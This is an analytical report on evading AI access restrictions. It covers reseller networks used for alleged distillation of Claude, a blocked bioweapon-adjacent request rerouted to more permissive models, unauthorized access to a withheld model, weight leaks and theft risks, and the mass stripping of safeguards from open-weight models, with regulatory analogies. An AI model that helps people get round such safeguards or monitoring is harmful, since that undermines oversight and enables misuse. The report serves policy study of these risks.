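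Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and clues about the infrastructure used to send them. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

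None of the three companies had replied publicly, or to journalists, when TechInformed reported the accusations. A later commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which was not written on the companies' behalf, argued that the US response reflected unease over China's progress in AI.

On 23 April 2026 the White House made a similar accusation in a memo describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by groups in China. It claimed the groups used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The White House promised to share information with US companies and look for ways to hold the groups accountable. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and would allow sanctions on them. Neither step imposed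 a penalty, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about all three developers.

The reported traffic then grew. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies, and gave these figures for five of them:

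| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic also said that MiniMax had set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect users' exchanges with American models. It accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Resellers can profit by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one, but these companies allegedly did the reverse to get training data.

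Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also holds the account records, so outsiders can't check most of its claims. The FBI and two other US agencies issued a joint warning in September that Chinese AI companies were running large distillation campaigns, but the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' evidence.

Even accurate counts of exchanges wouldn't show how much the Chinese models gained, because some exchanges served customers or graded other models' answers, and an exchange can range from one line to a long programming task. Just Security notes that the public record did not show how important distillation was to any particular company. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

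Team Cymru's measurements are inconclusive. Seventeen of the relays it measured sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought the volume might reflect large-scale automated use, but they couldn't read the requests. Programming tools could produce the same imbalance, because they resend long files and earlier messages with each new request.

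### Ordinary buyers

Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are a small part of a much larger public market, whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Most of these customers want a better or cheaper tool for their work. Qian says Anthropic and the White House misread the market by treating the networks of false accounts as something a few Chinese laboratories built to copy American models.

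A few laboratories could account for much of the traffic even if nearly all the customers were ordinary users. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If an ordinary programmer made 100 a day (an invented figure), it would take about 30,000 programmers to match that. There are no public data on how the traffic divides between laboratories and ordinary users.

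Anthropic's findings partly support Qian, since the network it described in February also carried unrelated customers' requests. These customers help the laboratories because their payments keep the resellers in business and their requests make a distillation campaign harder to spot. If a reseller sells its records, an ordinary programmer's work can also become training data for a laboratory that has no account with Anthropic.

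This is a reason to give harmless users a lawful alternative. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, sponsored research, and partnerships in which a colleague in a supported country runs the queries. These would draw some customers away from resellers, so a larger share of the remaining traffic would be suspicious. They would be less effective at drawing away customers who mainly want a 90 per cent discount. Anthropic would also have to relax a block that it says it maintains for national security reasons.

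### What resale does to safety

Resale mainly weakens the safety measures that depend on knowing who the user is. Anthropic sees the reseller's address and account, so it can't easily connect a series of worrying requests to one person. Its Clio system looks for patterns across accounts and once uncovered a network producing search-engine spam. Qian argues that a harmful project split across many resold accounts would be much harder to notice than spam.

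In a May 2026 case, one of Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from other companies.

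Anthropic still worked out roughly who these users were from what they wrote. Resale therefore makes users harder to identify, but not impossible, at least when they reveal something about themselves. However, Anthropic can report only the cases it noticed, and a careful user would leave fewer clues.

Filters that examine the request itself still work when it comes through a relay. In another case, a researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains reached Claude from an unsupported region but used only older, weaker models. Anthropic attributes this to the filters on its stronger models, and judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help. But a customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the work could also be beneficial. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to handle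 requests like this is to restrict advanced biology help to vetted users.

Buyers also risk getting a worse model than they paid for, and the reseller can read everything they send. Some Chinese developers have warned of fraud and blackmail based on leaked requests. Resellers can also harm people who never used one but rely on research done through one. In one safety test, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness under one attack, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested only a resold version would have thought the official model safer than it was.

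The people whose identities appear on the accounts may be even worse off. Qian reports that some suppliers forge documents or faces, while others recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. There is a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for less than $30. A face collected to open a Claude account could later be used to open a fraudulent bank account in the same person's name. The evidence of recruiting for Claude comes from informal conversations and desk research, and nobody has counted the people involved. Still, identity checks can harm people who are customers of neither Anthropic nor the resellers.

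### How much use the restrictions still prevent

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) states its position in its title. The size of the resale market clearly shows that many people get around the block on China. But no study measures how many people in China would use Claude if they could buy it lawfully, so nobody knows what share of that use the block prevents.

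The discounts make the answer particularly uncertain, because people use more of a service when it is cheap. Demirer and colleagues estimate from lawful sales that the price elasticity of demand is roughly −1.1. If that held for a 70 per cent discount, each remaining customer would use about 3.8 times as much. The block could then turn away three quarters of potential users and reduce total use by only about 6 per cent. The estimate is based on much smaller price changes, and some resellers would offer discounts even without a block. Still, total use may fall much less than the number of users.

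There is better evidence that some narrower restrictions work. A reseller can pass on only what one of its accounts can reach. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public and reports no distillation attempts against it, although people have reached an earlier Mythos model without permission by other means. Anthropic also says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, the most capable public model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to the next best ones, an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

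A survey of Chinese developers, including those who don't use Claude, could give a first estimate of the block's effect. Researchers could also compare Chinese use of Claude before and after the identity checks began, using a model without such checks as a control. Anthropic could count the accounts that failed a check, but it couldn't tell how many of their owners came back through a reseller.

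## Leaks of withheld models and the supply of unrestricted ones

Outsiders can get access to a model even when the developer keeps it off its public service, a step that should also keep the model out of the resale market. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026, and a group of outsiders was using it on the day the company announced it.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos Preview incident

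Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and developed many exploits. One flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

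Project Glasswing was a plan to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or a large cloud service, so most of them did not need a copy of the weights. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

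The leak became public on 21 April, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day of the announcement. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group located the model by combining this person's login details with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the address from the way Anthropic names its other models.

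The account comes from one anonymous source, but screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. The source's claim that the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models is unconfirmed.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Two days after the first report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings, so the public doesn't know when the access ended, what the group asked the model to do, or whether anyone else used the same route.

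Some security specialists harshly criticized Anthropic for apparently failing to notice the unauthorized use. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jake Williams says that a company with a model this dangerous should have had excellent systems for spotting unusual use. But activity from a genuine evaluator's account that involved no hacking would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary testing. Williams also suspects that Anthropic was withholding the model more because it lacked computing capacity than for security.

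David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The reported route was through an evaluation contractor rather than one of those companies, so having fewer partners would not have closed it. More partners still add risk. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a lapse per year, as assumed earlier, going from 50 to 200 partners would raise the yearly chance of at least one lapse from 40 to 87 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random forum did, which is possible, but the incident is not evidence for it.

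The restriction may have attracted the group. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity to a challenge in a hacking contest, where claiming unauthorised access counts as success. According to The Next Web, the forum existed to gather information about unreleased models. These people would have had no reason to break into a model that anyone could use. But a few curious intruders are a small problem if the alternative was to give everybody the same abilities.

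Anthropic could withdraw access to the model because Anthropic or a cloud company hosted it. It did this with the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the US government's order in June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview after the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access.

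### When the weights themselves leaked

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers at universities, public bodies and companies. About a week later, in March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The link used a file-sharing system in which each person who downloads the files can also pass them on, so Meta could not stop the distribution by having one server taken down.

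Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the files, with little practical effect, and said it would keep sharing its models with researchers. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop, which made the leaked copies useful to people without expensive chips. In June two US senators asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use for free. The leak had made a policy of approved access look weak, but Meta also had commercial reasons to publish, so it is unclear how much the leak influenced the decision.

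The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked model was a compressed version of an older one, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 and marked so that the company could recognise copies. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. A month later the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights.

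In both leaks, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so no one had to break into its systems. Meta had approved many researchers and Mistral had supplied only some early customers, but one careless or disloyal recipient was enough in each case. Mistral lost less because the leaked model was already out of date.

Neither model was especially dangerous by later standards, so these cases are weak evidence of the harm that a leak of today's best weights could do. They are better evidence that a developer has days at most to stop a popular model from spreading.

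### Protecting weights from theft

Stealing weights that a developer has never shared is much harder. In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to steal them and defined five levels of security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker | Assumed resources for one operation |
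|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

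RAND thought the fifth level was unachievable at the time and would require help from governments. Developers' public commitments fall short of it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing, but it excluded sophisticated insiders, so it is roughly level 3 with a significant gap. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do. The companies set these standards themselves, and a recommendation doesn't prove that the protection is in place.

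The exception for insiders matters because they already have access and so can do great damage with modest technical ability, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. The manager who stole Trenchant's exploits is an example. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files, though these concerned the company's AI chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

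AI may also make RAND's assumptions about attackers out of date. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). They reached data including meeting notes, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). Keeping the weights separate from ordinary business systems apparently worked. But if agents can do the work of skilled people, an attacker with a small budget may be able to mount an operation that RAND assigned to a better-funded one.

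None of these incidents was a theft of weights from a leading developer's own systems. That is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might never discover a theft by a state.

### Unrestricted models that nobody needs to steal

Many people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one, usually without breaking any law. Developers of open-weight models normally train them to refuse harmful requests, and other people alter the weights to remove this behaviour. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) measured the supply of these altered models.

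The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This gave them 17,727 repositories, the pages where users publish files. They used the AI model GPT-5 to sort the repositories and reject irrelevant ones, which made up about 30 per cent. The remaining 12,360 were all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They included 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The rest were mostly blends of several models, along with some datasets.

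The study's average is 2.4 repackaged copies per original, but one account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The average for all the others is about 1.9. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer. Deleting the original achieves little, since copies remain under other accounts and on other websites.

Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt the supply more by acting against a few repackagers than against hundreds of producers. One of the three has since disappeared from the site. Garcia and colleagues say copies of its models remain elsewhere, and others could take over the work with the same free software.

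Chinese base models underlie 38 per cent of all the repositories and Western ones 57 per cent. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Most of the Chinese models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and about half of the Western ones are versions of Meta's Llama. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to the popularity of Qwen rather than a preference for Chinese models. A Western government that stopped its own companies from publishing weights would not affect the supply of models built on Chinese ones.

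In late 2025, a free tool made it possible to remove a model's safeguards with a single command, and the number of new original unrestricted models then rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the number of applications built on unrestricted models had started to rise several months earlier, when the models became easier to install. The difficulty of installing them seems to have limited their use more than supply did.

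These counts are weak evidence of harm. They cover repositories, so a model with a million users counts the same as one that nobody has opened, and several repositories can contain the same model. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. The search also left out Chinese sharing sites and private channels, so the actual supply is probably larger.

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models, and classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This classification describes the applications' apparent purpose and doesn't show that anyone used them successfully in a crime. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent. A model that no longer refuses may still give a bad answer, and many of these models are small. In all, 41 per cent of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3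 is at least 350 times as large.

The free supply of unrestricted models probably removes most casual demand for stolen ones. Somebody who wants explicit fiction or an unfiltered chatbot has no reason to bribe an Anthropic employee. Hosted access is also cheap. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an unrestricted model, while Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25. But the small models are no substitute for a buyer who wants to find unknown flaws in an operating system. Free models may therefore shrink the black market but leave its most dangerous customers in it, though no study has tested this.

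### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

If substitutes are this easy to find, restricting a model may mainly change where people go. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Vicinius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative sends people to informal channels, foreign providers and models on their own computers. Authorities can see less of what happens there, so the restriction reduces visibility more than it reduces risk.

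The argument first requires that many excluded people find another route. Gomes points to chip smuggling, including a network that US authorities accused of moving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Such cases show that evasion happens, but the estimates for China suggest the controls have still reduced total computing power there.

His evidence on AI tools comes from a survey by the research company Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted between March and May 2025. It found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is weaker support than it looks:

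- The figure combines suspicion with evidence.
- An organisation counts whether one employee breaks the rule or all of them do. Suppose that 600 people at a company would use a public chatbot if they could, and that a ban leaves 50 who still do. The ban has stopped 92 per cent of them, but the company still belongs to the 69 per cent.
- Gomes's argument concerns restrictions without a supervised alternative, and the figure does not separate employers that offered an approved tool from those that did not. If employees ignored approved tools as well, his remedy would be less effective than he hopes.
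- The employees were using public services, whose providers could still see the requests. Their use was hidden from the employer, which is a smaller loss of visibility than when someone runs a model at home.

Gomes has a stronger case when he says that displaced use is harder to see. Nobody monitors a model on a private computer, and a Western regulator learns little from a Chinese provider. But publishing weights also makes use harder to see, including use by people who would have been content with a monitored service. Gomes would allow wide distribution and build checks into the chips that run the models, but he accepts that existing chips would operate for years with few such checks or none.

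He also argues that restriction misses the main weakness, because customers can remove safeguards from some closed models too. Researchers did this to a hosted OpenAI model in 2023 with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The provider of a hosted model can at least inspect the training examples, delete the altered version and close the account, none of which Meta could do with a downloaded copy of LLaMA.

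Gomes's conclusion depends most on how good the substitutes are. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and monitoring on a public service would stop 30 of them. If the provider shuts out all 100 and they all move to an unmonitored model, the number of people misusing AI rises from 70 to 100. The restriction still reduces harm if the substitute is less than 70 per cent as useful to them, and reduces it further if some give up or have to wait. In a real case, the researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains evaded a restriction by reaching Claude through a relay, but still got less help because they used only older models.

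A supervised alternative would improve the outcome in either case, and Gomes is right that it should keep more legitimate users under supervision. Project Glasswing provided such an alternative to about 50 organisations, and later to about 200. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such abilities to defend themselves, so nearly all defenders were still excluded.

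### How long withholding a model matters

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using a broad mix of tests. The lag can be longer for a particular skill. Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting flaws in April 2026, but in the July test described earlier, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any task.

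Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. That would be December 2026 to June 2027, about 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The prediction covers closed models as well as open ones, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as far ahead and its programme as urgent. Even so, developers should expect withholding a model to gain them months rather than years.

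A delay of a few months helps most when defenders can use it. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's first update on the programme, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Progress was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14 per cent). Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

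The timing of a leak therefore matters as much as its likelihood. If open-weight models would catch up after eight months, a public leak of the weights in the first week would eliminate nearly all of that delay, while a leak in the eighth month would shorten it by a few weeks at most. Developers need their strongest security at the start, when they are giving new partners and contractors access and publicity draws the most attention to the model.

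## Earlier regimes that settled access rules in advance

People can make better use of a delay of a few months when they know beforehand how long it will last and what they will get at the end. Governments set such terms in advance for refrigerant gases and nuclear technology, and security researchers did so for information about software flaws. In return for restraint or patience, the refrigerant rules offered more time and money, the nuclear rules offered technology under inspection, and the software rules offered eventual publication.

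### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and car air conditioners, but they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production in stages, and they soon tightened the schedule. Developed countries agreed to stop by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, according to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*.

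Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had 14 more years of legal CFC supply than richer countries. Richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that helped developing countries switch to other chemicals. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries another reason to join.

The gap between the two dates encouraged smuggling. *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), explains that rich countries were cutting their use of CFCs rapidly while factories in developing countries were still expanding. Smugglers could buy CFCs cheaply in developing countries and sell them at a high price in rich ones. Some labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in recycled CFCs was still legal.

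In the United States, a tax on CFCs, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995, widened the price gap. A $22 million fraud case in 1996 was the largest environmental tax case of its time, according to EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). At the 1995 rate, $22 million was the tax on roughly 1,900 tonnes of CFCs.

Substitutes were already on sale, but owners of older cars still needed CFCs for refills unless they paid for a conversion. In January 1997 Carol Browner, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that black-market CFCs were delaying the switch to substitutes, according to Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* (1997). The trade analyst Jim Vallette told the paper that smugglers could adapt to any enforcement, and that the underlying problem was continued production abroad.

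Some of that production was in Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline. Ten governments later contributed about $19 million towards closing Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. This resembles Jehiel and colleagues' idea of paying an owner not to sell, but closing a factory prevents sales more reliably than a smuggler's promise does.

The protocol's members added a licensing system only in 1997, after the smuggling had begun. They agreed that each country must license imports and exports of new, used and recycled substances. By October 2001, 63 countries had ratified this amendment, according to EIA's *Unfinished Business*. In 2005 illegal trade was still equal to an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade.

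Many licensing systems are still weak. The protocol requires export licences, but only 70 of the 100 systems its secretariat recently reviewed explicitly require them. Only 29 issue a separate licence for each shipment, and only 25 are fully electronic and connected to customs clearance. A voluntary scheme that began in 2006 lets an exporting country ask the importing country whether it expects a shipment. EIA reports an estimate that these checks have stopped at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade in the past decade, but most international trade takes place outside the scheme.

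Smuggling did not undo the phase-out. Governments have eliminated more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. Even earlier in the phase-out, illegal trade equal to 20 per cent of legal trade would have replaced only a small part of the lost supply. For example, if legal supply had fallen from 100 units to 10, smugglers would have replaced two of the 90 units lost.

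### The CFC-11 emissions

The protocol's most serious known breach came after the 2010 deadline. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (about 25 per cent) since 2012, although they should have been falling. A later study traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, to eastern China. EIA investigators also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

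China stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. This brought them back to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the average for 2008 to 2012. The remaining emissions came largely from old foam and equipment.

Illegal production must have been larger than the extra emissions, because foam releases the gas slowly. Still, the extra 13,000 tonnes was less than 4 per cent of the roughly 350,000 tonnes that the world emitted each year in the late 1980s. The breach shows that illegal production can occur even when a ban's dates have been public for decades and cheap substitutes exist.

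Scientists could find the breach without an informant or a seizure because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years and spreads around the world. They can therefore use a handful of monitoring stations to estimate global emissions, including those from unreported factories. Even so, nobody reported the rise for about five years, partly because few stations were close enough to locate its source.

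### Europe's HFC quotas

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2014 EU law set a schedule of shrinking quotas for 2015 to 2030, so companies knew years ahead that supply would fall sharply in 2018.

HFC prices still jumped as the EU approached the 2018 cut, which reduced supply by 37 per cent. They peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, according to EIA's *Europe's most chilling crime*. Taken at face value, those figures imply a price elasticity of demand between about −0.18 and −0.26, which is highly inelastic. Speculation may also have raised prices, so buyers may have been somewhat more responsive than this suggests. But they had limited room to respond, because a supermarket's cooling system lasts about 15 years and its owner cannot simply refill it with a different gas.

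Advance notice also let traders stockpile HFCs in 2017, as EIA noted in an earlier report. Stockpiling can soften a sudden cut, but EIA thought the stocks had made buyers too confident that supplies would last. Many large users were slow to switch from HFCs. In 2025 the retailer Carrefour reported that 76 per cent of its stores worldwide still relied on them.

The EU started cutting HFCs through quotas four years before the Montreal Protocol required any country to cut them. Smuggling began soon after, with reports of gas sold outside the quota system as early as 2016, according to EIA's *Illegal trade in refrigerants*. As with CFCs, smugglers could buy the gas cheaply in countries that had not yet begun controls.

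Estimates of the illegal trade vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The quantities are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming:

- From 2018 customs data, EIA estimated up to 16.3 million tonnes, or about 16 per cent of an annual quota of 100.3 million.
- EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020), from an association of HFC producers, put the amount most likely bound for illegal import at 15 million tonnes. It based this on unexplained growth in trade with the EU's neighbours.
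- EIA's *We expose illegal refrigerant trade in Europe* suggested 20 to 30 per cent of the legal trade in 2021, but warned that no accurate estimate was possible.
- In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal HFCs could make up as much as 30 per cent of the whole market, which would equal 43 per cent of lawful sales.
- The government of the German state of Hessen surveyed car repair shops in 2019 and found that about 25 per cent of one common HFC was illegal.

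EIA wants a faster phase-out and the producers lose sales to smugglers, so both have reason to publicise large figures. The Hessen survey is more independent but covers one gas in one region. If illegal trade equalled 15 to 43 per cent of lawful supply, the 37 per cent cut in lawful supply reduced total supply by only 10 to 28 per cent. The quotas probably still reduced total access, but by much less than the official figures imply.

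Illegal HFCs often sell for less than legal ones, contrary to the usual prediction for smuggled goods, because smugglers avoid the cost of quota, which works like a tax. In 2025, quota added about €62 to the price of a kilogram of R-404A, a refrigerant common in supermarkets. Service companies were paying about €80 a kilogram, while Italian dealers whom EIA suspected of illegal trade offered it for an average of €38.

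EU rules require HFC importers to show that they have quota, but don't require anyone further down the supply chain to prove that the gas came in lawfully. Smugglers can therefore bring HFCs through a member state with weak checks and sell them across the EU. In the Hessen survey, 68 per cent of respondents didn't know whether quota covered the gas they bought. Germany has required sellers to pass on proof since 2021.

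A 2024 revision of the EU law raised penalties and introduced real-time quota checks at customs. According to EIA, Belgium may have been the only member state to have connected its customs system by February 2026. The next large quota cut comes in 2027, from about 43 million tonnes to about 22 million. Companies have known the date for almost three years, so prices and seizures in 2027 will be a useful test of how much advance notice helps.

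### Peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, settled who could have nuclear weapons and what other members would get. It recognised five nuclear-armed states, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing plants that can also make material for bombs.

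In 1963, US president John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. This difference doesn't show how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because Kennedy wasn't forecasting what would happen without it, and many countries may have joined because they didn't want a bomb anyway. Illicit trade also continued, including A. Q. Khan's sales to Iran and Libya.

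Helping countries develop civilian nuclear technology may also help nuclear weapons spread. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors was associated with a higher risk.

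Part of this link could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help. Suppliers also choose whom to assist, a decision that Fuhrmann examined separately in an earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Researchers disagree about which kinds of help matter. Matthew Kroenig, who co-wrote a reply titled *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked proliferation to a much narrower category: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

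Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of agreements. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller calculated how often countries with and without reactors started seeking a weapon between 1954 and 2000:

| Country's situation in a given year | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Number of starts this implies |
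|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |

Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level, though the second came close. Miller also ran nine models, most of which controlled for factors such as wealth and industry. The estimated effect of nuclear power was not significant in any of them, and it was negative in seven. In one model that controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, a power programme raised the odds of seeking a weapon by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

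Only 15 weapons programmes started in the period, so these tests could easily miss a real effect, as Miller acknowledges. Recoding one country can change the results. Iran, for example, counts as having a power programme, although it had suspended work on its reactor when it began seeking a weapon. The results are good evidence that power reactors don't have a very large effect, but they don't refute Fuhrmann's finding about the broader range of help.

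Miller suggests that nuclear power programmes have political effects that offset the technical help they give towards building weapons. A country with a power programme buys regularly from foreign firms and has reactors that inspectors and spies can watch. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel. Of the 12 countries that made fuel for the most common type of reactor, 11 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require inspections as a condition of export.

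Lawful access to nuclear technology can make a country much easier to monitor, even if it also gives that country useful skills. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there, partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor.

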